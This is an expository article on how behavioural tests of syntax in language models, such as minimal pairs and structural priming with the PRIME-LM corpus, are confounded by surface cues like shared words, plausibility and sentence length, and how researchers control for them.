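# Controlling for surface cues in behavioural tests of syntax in language models

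## What a behavioural test of syntax measures, and how a model can pass without syntax

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the words before it. It learns to do this from ordinary writing, without being given rules of grammar. For about ten years, linguists and computer scientists have asked whether it learns some grammar anyway. Some examine the inside of the network. Others run behavioural tests, in which they choose sentences carefully, record the probabilities the model assigns, and infer from the pattern what the model has learned.

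Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 studies of Transformers, the network design behind current models, and concluded that these models have a good deal of syntactic knowledge. The models score higher on behavioural tests of formal phenomena such as agreement than on tests of phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. But these scores measure the probabilities a model assigns, and the inference from those probabilities to knowledge of grammar fails if something simpler than grammar could have produced the same score.

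### How a language model scores a sentence

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Since such products are tiny, researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

Most current models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the sum is calculated the same way. Surprisal is the negative log probability, −log₂ p for a single word in its context. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the total over its words or, in some studies, the average.

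The probability a model assigns to a sentence doesn't by itself show whether the sentence is grammatical, because it also depends on other factors. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, list word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge among them. For example, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found that GPT-2, an early Transformer model, assigns a higher surprisal, meaning a lower probability, to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People mostly write about one moon, and here that affects the probability more than the missing "s" does.

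### Hierarchical structure and linear order

Syntax is the grouping of words into phrases, and of phrases into larger phrases. It is distinct from word order, which is one way a language signals the grouping. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) illustrate this in *Schrödinger's Tree* by comparing English and Finnish. English marks the subject mainly by placing it before the verb, while Finnish uses a case ending, but the underlying structure is much the same.

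Subject-verb agreement shows why the difference between syntactic structure and word order matters. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb is plural because "keys" is plural. "Cabinet" is closer to the verb but doesn't affect its form, because it belongs to a phrase inside the subject. Linguists call such a noun an attractor because it differs in number from the true subject and can lead people to make agreement errors. A rule based only on word order, such as "agree with the most recent noun", would give "is".

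The rule "agree with the first noun" would get that sentence right, but it fails on "The bankers knew the officer smiles," an example from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018). The nearest-noun rule works on this second sentence. A rule that finds the subject of each verb works on both.

Relative clauses, which are clauses that modify a noun, offer a second contrast of this kind. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, illustrate the two main sorts with nearly the same words:

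- Subject relative clause: "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers." The baker is the subject of "baked".
- Object relative clause: "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers." The cake is the object of "baked".

Each relative clause has a gap where the modified noun would otherwise stand, before "baked" in the subject relative and after it in the object relative. The gap is unmarked, so readers infer it from the sentence's structure. A model that treats the two types of clause differently may also be inferring the gap from structure, or it may be responding to a surface cue.

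### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ as little as possible. The simplest example in Marvin and Linzen's set is "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". A model passes a pair if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Its score is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing at random would score 50% on average.

Suppose, with invented figures, that "The author" has a surprisal of 14 bits in both sentences, and that "laughs" adds 9 bits and "laugh" adds 11. The model passes the item because the grammatical sentence has the lower total, 23 bits against 25. The words before the verb add the same amount to both totals, so some researchers compare only the two verbs in their shared context. This doesn't work when the error can't be located in a single word. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most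 students have ever lived here" is not, because "ever" needs a negative word earlier in the sentence. Marvin and Linzen therefore score whole sentences.

Hu and colleagues give the method a formal footing. They treat the probability of a sentence as the product of two things, how likely anyone is to express that message and whether the writer expresses it grammatically. Write m for the message, ε for the small chance of a slip, and A for a term that they assume to be roughly constant across pairs. Then, approximately:

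log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the message, but the message still affects the probabilities when sentences are not paired. This also answers critics of the method who say that a model with real grammatical knowledge should place all grammatical sentences above some probability threshold and all ungrammatical ones below it. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, models passed about 80% of minimal pairs but separated pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly.

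The derivation shows that a difference in probability can track grammaticality. It holds for any model with reasonably accurate probabilities, however the model arrives at them. A model that had only learned that "author laughs" is a more common pair of words than "author laugh" would also pass the item. Whether success on minimal pairs indicates genuine syntactic ability is still up for debate, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

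### Structural priming

The other main design comes from psycholinguistics. After reading or hearing a sentence with a certain structure, people are more likely to use that structure and find it easier to process, even when the words are new. For example, English can describe a transfer as "The boy threw the ball to the dog" or "The boy threw the dog the ball", and encountering one makes people more likely to expect the same structure again. If a language model shows this effect, its state after the first sentence (the prime) must contain information relevant to the structure of the second (the target).

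Researchers prime a model in two ways. In priming by context, they place the prime directly before the target and leave the model itself unchanged. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measure the effect as

log P(target X | prime X) − log P(target X | prime Y)

where X and Y are the two structures and the two primes use the same nouns and verb. Since the target is the same in both terms, how probable it was to begin with does not matter.

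In priming by further training, also called adaptation, the experimenter briefly trains a finished model on a small set of sentences with one structure, then measures how far surprisal falls on new sentences. This fall is called the adaptation effect. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, used 20 sentences for adaptation and 50 for testing. They reasoned that if adapting to object relatives lowers surprisal on other object relatives more than on subject relatives, the model must represent the two differently. Because surprisal can fall further on sentences where it starts high, they subtract the part of the effect that a linear relationship with initial surprisal predicts. Sinclair and colleagues found that this relationship was not linear in their own data, which is one reason they compare two primes on a single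 target.

The two versions are vulnerable to different surface cues. With one prime in the context, the model may simply repeat words it has just seen. With 20 training sentences built the same way, the model can learn anything they all share, whether or not it has to do with structure. A third version tests priming in what the model writes. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had models complete sentences after a prime and counted the structures they produced. They found priming there too, and more of it when the unfinished sentence repeated a noun from the prime.

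### Surface cues

A surface cue is any regularity that predicts the right answer without reference to phrase structure. The table gives an example of each common kind.

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Shared words | Prime and target both contain "to", and a word just seen becomes more probable |
| Frequent word pairs | "that the" occurs in "the cake that the baker baked" and not in "the baker that baked the cake" |
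| Vocabulary typical of a construction | The object relatives in a set begin with things (cake, conspiracy), the subject relatives with people (baker, employee) |
| Word position | The third word of every sentence of one type is "that" |
| Word frequency | The singular form of a verb is the more frequent one, and wins whatever the subject |
| Length | "The cake the baker baked" has one word fewer than "The cake that the baker baked", so less surprisal to add up |

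Kodner and Gupta identified the cue from word pairs and raised the suspicion about vocabulary. Prasad and colleagues drew attention to position and length as cues in their own materials. A model adapted to "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country" might learn to expect an object relative clause, but it might just as well learn to expect nine words, three of them determiners such as "the", with "that" in third place. To guard against this, they added optional adjectives and adverbs to some sentences. This changes positions and lengths but leaves "that the" intact unless a word comes between the two.

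Position can also mislead when two sentences have no words in common, because they may still share a sequence of parts of speech, such as determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun. Sinclair and colleagues state that structural priming, as they define it, includes the effect of such sequences. Priming between sentences with different words is therefore evidence of something more general than vocabulary, but not yet of hierarchical structure.

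Word frequency has only a small effect on accuracy in minimal pairs when the words occur in both sentences. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt a large set of minimal pairs with progressively rarer nouns, verbs and adjectives. Sentence probability fell steadily in every model, but accuracy dropped by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common and the rarest band. The frequency of the word that differs between the two sentences can still affect which one the model prefers. Partly for this reason, Marvin and Linzen include singular and plural subjects in equal measure, so that a model that always favours the singular verb scores 50%.

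### When a pass counts as evidence

Kodner and Gupta state the basic principle that a behavioural test supports a claim about syntax only if a system without syntax would fail it. If such a system passes, a model's success on the test is not evidence that the model has syntax. The model may still have learned both the syntactic structure and the surface cue, but the test cannot distinguish it from a model that has learned only the cue.

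Kodner and Gupta complain that researchers often don't check whether their tests meet this principle. Marvin and Linzen did check, using an n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words and so cannot represent a phrase of arbitrary length. The model performed largely at chance, and they took this as the reason a good score on their pairs should be meaningful. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, designed most of their tests so that a model with a window of five words could do no better than chance.

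The check matters more when test sentences come from templates. A template is a sentence frame with slots that a program fills from word lists, for example "the", then one of {author, pilot, …}, then one of {laughs, smiles, …}. Researchers have good reason to use templates, because hard cases are rare in natural text. Linzen and colleagues found that a network shown only the nouns before a verb still predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time. A template can produce thousands of hard cases, and Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 sentence pairs this way.

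Sentences generated from a template are more uniform than sentences from a corpus, where a stray regularity in one sentence is likely to be missing from the next. Every item in a template set has the same frame, so a cue in the frame appears in every item, and generating ten thousand more items only makes the misleading result more precise. The word lists used to fill the templates reduce variety further. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) criticises tests of this kind for relying on a limited group of hand-chosen verbs.

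A test designer can control for a surface cue in two ways. The first is to change the items. The designer can remove the cue, by making sure that prime and target share no words or by balancing singular and plural, and can also build items in which following the cue gives the wrong answer. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", will wrongly choose a singular verb. The second way is to leave the items unchanged and measure how well a baseline that has the cue but no syntax scores on them.

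Researchers can remove only the cues they have thought of. A baseline can expose a cue that nobody suspected, but only if it can use that kind of cue. An n-gram model uses only a few neighbouring words, so its failure doesn't rule out cues from vocabulary spread across the whole sentence. A network adapted on sentences with their words in random order gets that vocabulary without the original word order. Kodner and Gupta ran both baselines on the relative-clause test of Prasad and colleagues, and both passed.

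## Keeping shared words out of the test items

In a priming test, the most obvious surface cue is a word that appears in both the prime and the target. The experimenter can mistake the effect of repeating that word for an effect of structure.

The simplest remedy is to write primes and targets that share no words. Sinclair and colleagues used templates to generate PRIME-LM, a collection of about 1.3 million prime-target pairs. It shows how far designers can take this approach in English and where it stops working.

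### How PRIME-LM separates the vocabularies

The collection uses two pairs of structures, each expressing the same content in two ways. A transfer can take the double-object dative form ("The boss gave the dog a bone") or the prepositional-object dative form ("The boss gave a bone to the dog"). An ordinary action can take the active form ("The actor followed the student") or the passive ("The student was followed by the actor").

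Sinclair and colleagues took their nouns and verbs from a set of word-association norms, which record the words people think of when they see another word. They kept only words among the 5,000 most common in a large corpus of American English, so that rare words would not distort the probabilities. They labelled by hand which kinds of noun each verb can take. "Wash", for example, needs a person to do the washing and a person or object to be washed. Three native speakers then checked a sample of sentences for every verb, and the researchers removed a few verbs that sounded awkward in the double-object form. This left 119 nouns, 48 verbs for the active and passive sentences, and 16 verbs for the datives.

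The main part of the collection, the core corpus, pairs primes with targets under these restrictions:

| Restriction | Example | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Different nouns and verbs | "pilot", "bought" in the prime; "professor", "sent" in the target | The model repeats a content word |
| Different determiners | "a" or "an" in one sentence, "the" in the other | The model repeats "the", or a pattern built around it |
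| Different prepositions in datives | "for" in one, "to" in the other | The model repeats "to" |
| Different auxiliaries in passives | "was" in one, "is" in the other | The model repeats "was" |
| No association between the content words | If people answer "nurse" to "doctor", the two cannot appear across a pair | One word makes a related word more probable |
| Ten primes for each target | 1,500 targets, so 15,000 pairs for each structure | One unusual prime decides the result |

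A dative item from the core corpus looks like this:

- Prepositional-object prime: "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney"
- Double-object prime: "A pilot bought an attorney a pie"
- Prepositional-object target: "The professor sent the tea to the band"

The target shares no words with either prime, except that a passive target shares "by" with a passive prime. For example, "by" appears in both the prime "The beer was purchased by the nurse" and the target "An engine is wrapped by a colonel". English has no other preposition for introducing the agent of a passive. Leaving out the agent ("An engine is wrapped") would remove "by", but the passive would then lack information that the matching active is supposed to share.

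The remaining "by" is a problem because only the passive prime contains it. A model could therefore favour passive targets after passive primes just because it has recently seen "by".

### Measuring the effect with two primes and one target

Sinclair and colleagues call their measure, which compares two primes on a single target, the Priming Effect:

Priming Effect = log P(target | same-structure prime) − log P(target | other-structure prime)

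In the example above, the experimenter gives the model "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney." as context and adds up the log probabilities of the words in the target, "The professor sent the tea to the band". The experimenter then repeats this with "A pilot bought an attorney a pie." as the context. Suppose the totals, in natural logarithms, are −41.0 and −41.9 (invented figures). The Priming Effect is −41.0 − (−41.9) = 0.9. Since e^0.9 is about 2.5, the target is about 2.5 times as probable after the prime that shares its structure as after the other prime. The target's final score is the average over its ten primes.

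The alternative is to use one prime structure and compare its effect on two targets, as Prasad and colleagues did with their adaptation effect. However, the two targets usually start from different levels of surprisal. Suppose one starts at 60 bits and the other at 40, and seeing any sentence lowers surprisal by a tenth. The first target falls by 6 bits and the second by 4, and the extra 2 bits look like structural priming even though structure did not cause them. Prasad and colleagues corrected for this with a method that assumes a linear relationship between the starting surprisal and the drop, with even scatter around the line. Sinclair and colleagues found that their own data met neither condition.

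With one target and two primes, the same tenth comes off both terms, and the Priming Effect is zero.

The subtraction also removes some effects of vocabulary. Both primes contain the same nouns and verb, so a preference for recently seen nouns has the same effect after either prime. But the subtraction can't remove the effect of a word that appears in only one prime, such as "for" or "by". It also can't remove a tendency to repeat a noun in the position where it last appeared, because the nouns' positions differ between the primes.

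Scores can also mislead because a prime of one structure may raise the probability of whatever follows, matching or not. In DialoGPT-small, a version of GPT-2 trained further on dialogue, a passive prime raised the probability of active targets more than an active prime did. Someone who tested only passive targets would have reported strong priming. Sinclair and colleagues therefore calculate the effect separately for each target structure. They count positive effects for both structures as evidence of structural priming and, to a lesser extent, a positive effect for one with roughly none for the other. If one effect is positive and the other negative, they treat the result as a bias towards one kind of prime.

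### What GPT-2 large did on the core corpus

Of the eleven Transformer models in the study, only GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL had positive effects for all four structures. The table gives the share of cases in which GPT-2 large assigned the target a higher probability after the same-structure prime. A model that ignored structure would score about 50%. The last column shows the Priming Effect when the prime was an exact copy of the target, which serves as a ceiling.

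| Target | Same-structure prime better | Priming Effect with an identical prime |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 60.5% | 2.5 |
| Passive | 81.0% | 7.2 |
| Prepositional object | 65.4% | 9.2 |
| Double object | 72.1% | 10.1 |

The passive has the highest score, 81.0%, but some of that may come from the word "by", because passive targets were the only ones that still shared a word with the same-structure prime and not with the other prime. The two dative results are cleaner, because the model had no word to repeat, but they are also modest. About a third of prepositional-object targets were at least as probable after the other-structure prime as after the same-structure one.

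A core prime and target with the same structure also have their parts of speech in the same order, so using separate vocabularies doesn't remove that cue. Sinclair and colleagues varied the order by adding adjectives and prepositional phrases, as in "A lady with a red bag chased a minister". The Priming Effect stayed positive in every condition, though it shrank in several. They conclude that the model carries over some hierarchical structure as well as the sequence of parts of speech. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because at most one noun phrase per sentence was made more complex and the rest of the sequence stayed the same.

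A failure on this test is also hard to interpret. Sinclair and colleagues found no notable priming in two LSTMs, an older type of network. Both had been trained on corpora with the sentences in shuffled order, so their training did not reward carrying information from one sentence to the next. They could have represented structure within a sentence well and still shown no priming.

### Putting the shared words back

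To find out how much the restrictions mattered, Sinclair and colleagues relaxed them one at a time and retested GPT-2 large. They let prime and target share one noun, all their nouns, the verb, or all their function words but no content words.

Word overlap generally made priming much stronger, although no condition reached the ceiling. Repeating the verb strengthened priming more than repeating one noun or even all the nouns. However, repeating function words gave the largest boost for active and double-object targets. This surprised the researchers, because studies of people had given little reason to expect it.

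It's also surprising because active and double-object sentences have no "by" or "to", so the only function words to repeat are determiners, which occur in both primes. A simple preference for recently seen words should therefore cancel out, though a preference for short patterns would not. Take the active prime "The soldier wanted the pie" and its passive version, "The pie was wanted by the soldier". The word straight after the verb is "the" in the active version and "by" in the passive. A model that had picked up "after the verb, write 'the'" from the active prime would give "the" a higher probability after "carried" in "The manager carried the book". In the double-object case, the pattern would be "after the first object, write 'the'".

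This is one possible explanation, and the experiment doesn't test it. Sinclair and colleagues say they can't tell whether overlap strengthens the match between two structures or affects the probabilities separately. The distinction makes little difference to test design. If a designer chooses new nouns and verbs for every target but builds every sentence with "the" and "to", the test still contains the kind of overlap that had the largest effect on two of the four structures.

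Related words also matter, though less. When Sinclair and colleagues replaced the unrelated verbs with similar ones, such as "struck" in the prime and "beaten" in the target, the effect rose by about as much as when all the nouns were similar. The increase was smaller for prepositional-object targets.

### Which words matter in newer models

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, ran the dative part of PRIME-LM on GPT-2 large (2019) and seven newer models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, each with about 7 billion parameters. The newer models showed more lopsided priming than GPT-2 large, whereas clearer effects in both directions would be expected if size alone made priming more structural. They favoured double-object priming, while people usually show stronger priming for the prepositional object. Across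 the models, only 26 to 38% of core items had a positive effect for both structures.

Part of the negative correlation between the two directions is an arithmetic effect of shared words. The two versions of a dative target begin with the same words, such as "The girl gave the", which don't show which structure is coming. If the double-object prime makes those words more probable, it raises the effect for the double-object target and lowers the effect for the prepositional-object target by the same amount. Jumelet and colleagues therefore split the Priming Effect into a contribution from each word and recalculated it from the second noun onwards, where the two targets diverge. In the chat version of Llama 2, the correlation weakened from −0.76 to −0.52. Anyone using the measure on datives should probably leave out the shared words too.

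The word-by-word scores also show where in the sentence the priming happens. In the core corpus, the most consistent effects came at the start of the second object phrase, on "to" in the prepositional-object structure and on the determiner in the double-object structure. When the prime and target shared a noun, the extra priming appeared only on that noun, which looks like plain repetition. Repeating the verb had a wider effect. It raised the probability of the preposition, which had to repeat along with the verb, but also of nouns that were not in the prime. After "gave the", a double-object prime with the same verb made nouns for people more probable, while a prepositional-object prime made nouns for things more probable. Copying a word can't explain this effect, but it may reflect knowledge about one verb rather than about datives in general.

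Jumelet and colleagues then fitted a regression to 30,000 items, half of them from the core corpus, to see what predicts the strength of priming. They also split function words into determiners and prepositions, which the earlier study had only tested together. These are the coefficients for overlap:

| Word in common | Prepositional-object priming | Double-object priming |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 1.49 | 1.54 |
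| Determiners | 1.01 | 1.67 |
| Preposition | 1.03 | 0.24 |
| Subject noun | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| First object noun | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| Second object noun | 0.47 | 0.72 |

Determiners are the strongest predictor of double-object priming, ahead of the verb, consistent with the result from GPT-2 large. Prepositions matter mostly for the structure that contains one. Similarity of meaning between different words had small coefficients, at most 0.17. All these figures are rough because the regressions account for only about a quarter of the variation in priming (26% and 23%) and, according to the published summaries, the fitting procedure did not converge.

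Two other predictors suggest that the models do more than repeat words. Priming was stronger when the same-structure prime had a higher surprisal, and when the prime's verb appeared in the structure that the model did not prefer for it. Psycholinguists call this the inverse frequency effect and have found it in people. It may help explain the lopsided results, because the models preferred most verbs in the prepositional-object form, which made double-object primes less expected. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, use the same effect to ask whether models learn from their context by correcting their prediction errors. There is no obvious reason why a model that only copied words would respond more to an unexpected structure. So a priming score on sentences with shared words probably reflects both structure and repetition, and the core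 restrictions let an experimenter measure the effect of structure with less influence from repetition.

### Do people respond to shared words in the same way?

People mostly don't seem to need repeated function words for strong priming, which makes the effect of these words on models more of a worry. Adults show priming even when prime and target have different function words, according to the research reviewed in *The Effects of Animacy and Syntax on Priming*. Repeating content words can strengthen priming in people, but it depends on the word. In the experiments of *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026), repeating the verb strengthened priming and repeating the subject did not, even though the researchers had reversed the usual order of the two.

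The most direct comparison of people and models is *Structural priming in humans and large language models*, a 2026 journal article by Sinclair, Klimovich-Gray and others. According to Pucci and colleagues, it found that models predict human priming less well when prime and target share function words, possibly because word repetition affects models more than it affects people. They add that even the direction of the effect can differ between people and models on individual items. Function-word overlap is therefore a problem for anyone who uses a model to predict human behaviour, as well as for tests of syntax.

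The human results depend on the setting too. The 2026 comparison used isolated pairs of sentences, as PRIME-LM does. *Structural Priming in Narrative Contexts* (Guliaeva, Konopka and colleagues, 2026) recorded brain activity while 22 people read short stories containing three primes and a target. Its preliminary data showed priming only for prepositional-object targets, and none in the scalp regions that the study of isolated pairs had pointed to.

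### Priming in sentences the model writes

All the results for models so far come from fixed targets, where the experimenter chooses every word. When the model writes the target itself, the experimenter can control only the prime and the target's opening words. In September 2026, Pucci and colleagues used core pairs from PRIME-LM to test seven models, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, by giving them an opening such as "The student sent the" and letting them finish the sentence. A small language model then classified each completion as prepositional-object, double-object or neither.

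The table gives the lowest and highest share of completions of each type among the seven models.

| What came before the unfinished sentence | Prepositional-object completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2–10.5% | 1.3–3.7% |
| A sentence that is not a dative | 7.5–9.7% | 2.2–3.6% |
| A dative with the other structure | 18.0–21.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| A dative with the same structure | 24.2–30.8% | 6.9–11.6% |
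| The same, with a noun from the prime in the opening words | 31.1–38.1% | 17.2–28.2% |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison used. Averaged over the models, prepositional-object completions rose from about 9% with no prime to 27% after a matching prime, but they also rose to 20% after a double-object prime. More than half of the rise therefore came from seeing a dative of any kind, perhaps because a sentence about a transfer makes another transfer more likely. Only the other 7 points depend on the prime having the right structure, and this difference corresponds to the Priming Effect formula. It was statistically significant in every model for both structures, though in two models it was under 4 points for the prepositional object.

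When the opening words reused a person from the prime, so that "gave a toy to a man" was followed by "The man sent the", double-object completions at least roughly doubled in every model (final row of the table). Pucci and colleagues attribute this to coherence between the sentences. The repeated noun could equally be the cause, and they say further work must separate the two.

Even when the opening contained no repeated noun, the models repeated words from the prime. Completions with the prime's structure shared more words with it than other completions did. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because two prepositional-object sentences are likely to contain the same preposition. But it means that the core corpus keeps the vocabularies separate only until the model starts writing. About 70% of the primed completions were longer than the prime, which Pucci and colleagues take as evidence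 against simple copying of its parts of speech. A longer sentence can still begin with the same sequence, so the difference in length doesn't rule out copying.

The classifier's labels are another weak point. Pucci and colleagues labelled 2,700 completions from three of the models by hand and compared these labels with the classifier's. The two agreed 86 to 90% of the time, but most of the completions were non-datives, which were easier to recognise. For EuroLLM-1.7B, only half of the completions that the classifier labelled as prepositional-object really were.

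In the hand-labelled sample the evidence for priming was much weaker. Each figure below is a percentage of completions, from groups of 100.

| Model and structure | No prime | Non-dative prime | Same-structure prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-1.7B, prepositional object | 6 | 14 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, prepositional object | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Phi-2, prepositional object | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B, double object | 5 | 9 | 7 |
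| Gemma-2-2B, double object | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Phi-2, double object | 8 | 5 | 9 |

After correction for multiple tests, only one of the twelve comparisons was significant: Phi-2 wrote more prepositional-object sentences after a matching prime than after no prime. There was no reliable effect for double objects, and in two models they were slightly more common after a non-dative prime than after a double-object prime. This analysis also leaves out the stricter comparison with a dative of the other structure. The groups are small, so an effect of a few percentage points could easily go undetected. For now, the evidence for structural priming in generated text without repeated words comes mainly from the automatic labels. Reusing a noun had a clearer effect in the hand-labelled sample, raising double-object completions from 7 to 21% in EuroLLM-1.7B and from 4 to 18% in Gemma-2-2B.

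### The few constructions that allow it

English datives suit this control unusually well. The double-object form needs no marker word, and the prepositional-object form has two, "to" and "for", so a designer can put one in the prime and the other in the target. But each verb accepts only one of them, and PRIME-LM ended up with just 16 dative verbs. Both words are also prepositions, so a model that has learned to treat them alike could still respond to the resemblance.

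Many other constructions depend on one particular word. Passives with an agent need "by", comparatives such as "taller than" need "than", and infinitives such as "wants to leave" need "to". For these, a designer can change every content word and most of the function words but has to keep the word that marks the construction.

One way to avoid this is to put the prime in one language and the target in another, as *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) does. The words that mark the construction then differ, as do all the others. This method needs a model trained on both languages and a construction that exists in both, and the model may have learned that the two marker words are translations of each other. Within a single language, if the prime and target can't share any words, few constructions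 other than datives can be tested.

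## Choosing between plausible and nonsensical sentences

A felicity constraint requires every generated sentence to make plausible sense. Sinclair and colleagues applied one by labelling which nouns can go with "wash", and Prasad and colleagues applied one to their relative clauses. The constraint keeps odd meanings from distorting the probabilities, but it also limits which words can appear in which construction, and a model can use those limits as a surface cue.

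### Why test designers avoid nonsense

In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to show that a sentence can be grammatical but nonsensical. The same words in reverse order are both nonsensical and ungrammatical. English speakers easily hear the difference, although neither string is likely to appear in ordinary text.

Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, tested all 120 orders of Chomsky's five words. They doubted that a seven-point scale would separate strings that were all nonsense, so they showed people two at a time and asked which was more acceptable. Three other orders ranked above Chomsky's own, among them "green colorless ideas sleep furiously". A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, got 35% of the comparisons with Chomsky's sentence wrong, while a recurrent network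 (the family that includes LSTMs) got 12% wrong. Sprouse and colleagues take this as support for Chomsky's argument that n-gram models can't easily tell odd meaning from bad grammar.

In a minimal pair, an odd meaning should matter less, because both sentences have it. BLiMP, a widely used benchmark with 67 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, defends its odder sentences this way. The derivation by Hu and colleagues supports this argument as long as the two sentences express the same message. It doesn't apply to a pair such as "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself", where a model might prefer the ungrammatical sentence because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

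Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) dispute this defence in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*. They object to BLiMP sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" and to "the lie on the foot is flat" from Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary. They argue that even if both sentences in a pair are equally odd, the oddness might interact with the grammatical contrast. They cite Sprouse and colleagues as evidence that implausibility can affect even a forced choice, but the forced-choice items in that study were all nonsense, so there were no plausible versions for comparison.

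*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) gives a clearer example of such an interaction. One of its nonsensical Italian items reads, word for word, "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", and the task is to choose the singular or plural form of "pedestrian". The singular is correct because the adjective is intended to describe the orchard. In a sensible sentence, the meaning would usually show which noun the adjective belongs to. Here it doesn't, and both the Italian speakers and the network attached "pedestrian" to "rules" and chose the plural. The test counts this as an error, although the plural is correct Italian for that reading.

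### How plausible words connect sets that share none

Requiring sentences to be plausible can make the types of nouns differ between constructions. This is easiest to see in a test that adapts a model to one construction and then measures surprisal on new sentences. Suppose a designer generates object relatives from the template "The [noun] that the [noun] [verb] …" with the verbs "baked", "wrote" and "delivered". The first noun has to be something a person can bake, write or deliver. In the matching subject relatives ("The baker that baked the bread …"), the first noun has to be a person.

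The designer then splits the vocabulary so that no content word appears in both sets, putting "bread" and "letter" in the adaptation sentences and "cake" and "report" in the test sentences. But in ordinary text "bread" and "cake" occur in similar places, such as after "ate the" and before "was stale". A language model learns to treat such words alike because this improves its predictions, so training it further on sentences that begin with "The bread" will probably make "The cake" a more probable opening too.

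As a result, surprisal falls further on the new object relatives than on the subject relatives. The model may have learned only that sentences now tend to begin with inanimate nouns, although the larger drop suggests that it has recognised the structure.

Verbs can have the same effect. Kodner and Gupta point out that verbs that suit object relatives probably behave alike in other constructions too, and they suggest that this similarity partly explains the results of Prasad and colleagues. Longer word lists wouldn't solve the problem, since every new word would have to satisfy the same constraint.

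PRIME-LM is less exposed to this cue, because most of the effect of related nouns cancels between its two primes.

Plausible word combinations can also reveal the correct verb form within a single sentence. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", an example from Gulordava and colleagues, a model could choose "bark" over "barks" because it has learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without working out which noun is the subject.

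### Nonsense made from real words

The alternative is to write grammatical but meaningless sentences. Kodner and Gupta suggest adding such sentences to priming tests, which they say might reduce the problem. Gulordava and colleagues had already used the method to test agreement in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian.

They began with treebanks, which are collections of real sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. They looked for pairs of words that must agree in number, such as a subject and its verb, with at least three words in between. From each sentence they made nine nonsensical versions, replacing every content word with a random one of the same part of speech and the same grammatical form. A plural noun, for example, could only replace another plural noun. They left the function words alone and avoided words that often serve as more than one part of speech. One English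 item changed like this:

- Original: "It presents the case for marriage equality and states …"
- Nonsensical: "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds …"

The model passes the second item if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find", even if other words are more probable than both. Neither form was ever the most probable next word in a nonsensical sentence, because the model gave higher probabilities to common words that fitted better.

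Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs on Wikipedia text in each language and compared them with simpler systems. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| System and sentences | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsensical | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| LSTM limited to five words, original | 81.8 | 70.2 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
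| LSTM limited to five words, nonsensical | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| 5-gram model, original | 63.9 | 63.4 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| 5-gram model, nonsensical | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| Always the more frequent form, nonsensical | 54.1 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 54.0 |

The full LSTM scored 7 to 14 points lower on nonsensical sentences than on plausible ones, but still far higher than the 5-gram model, which did about as well as always choosing the more frequent form. Neither memorised word sequences nor knowledge of which things do what can therefore explain the LSTM's score on nonsensical sentences.

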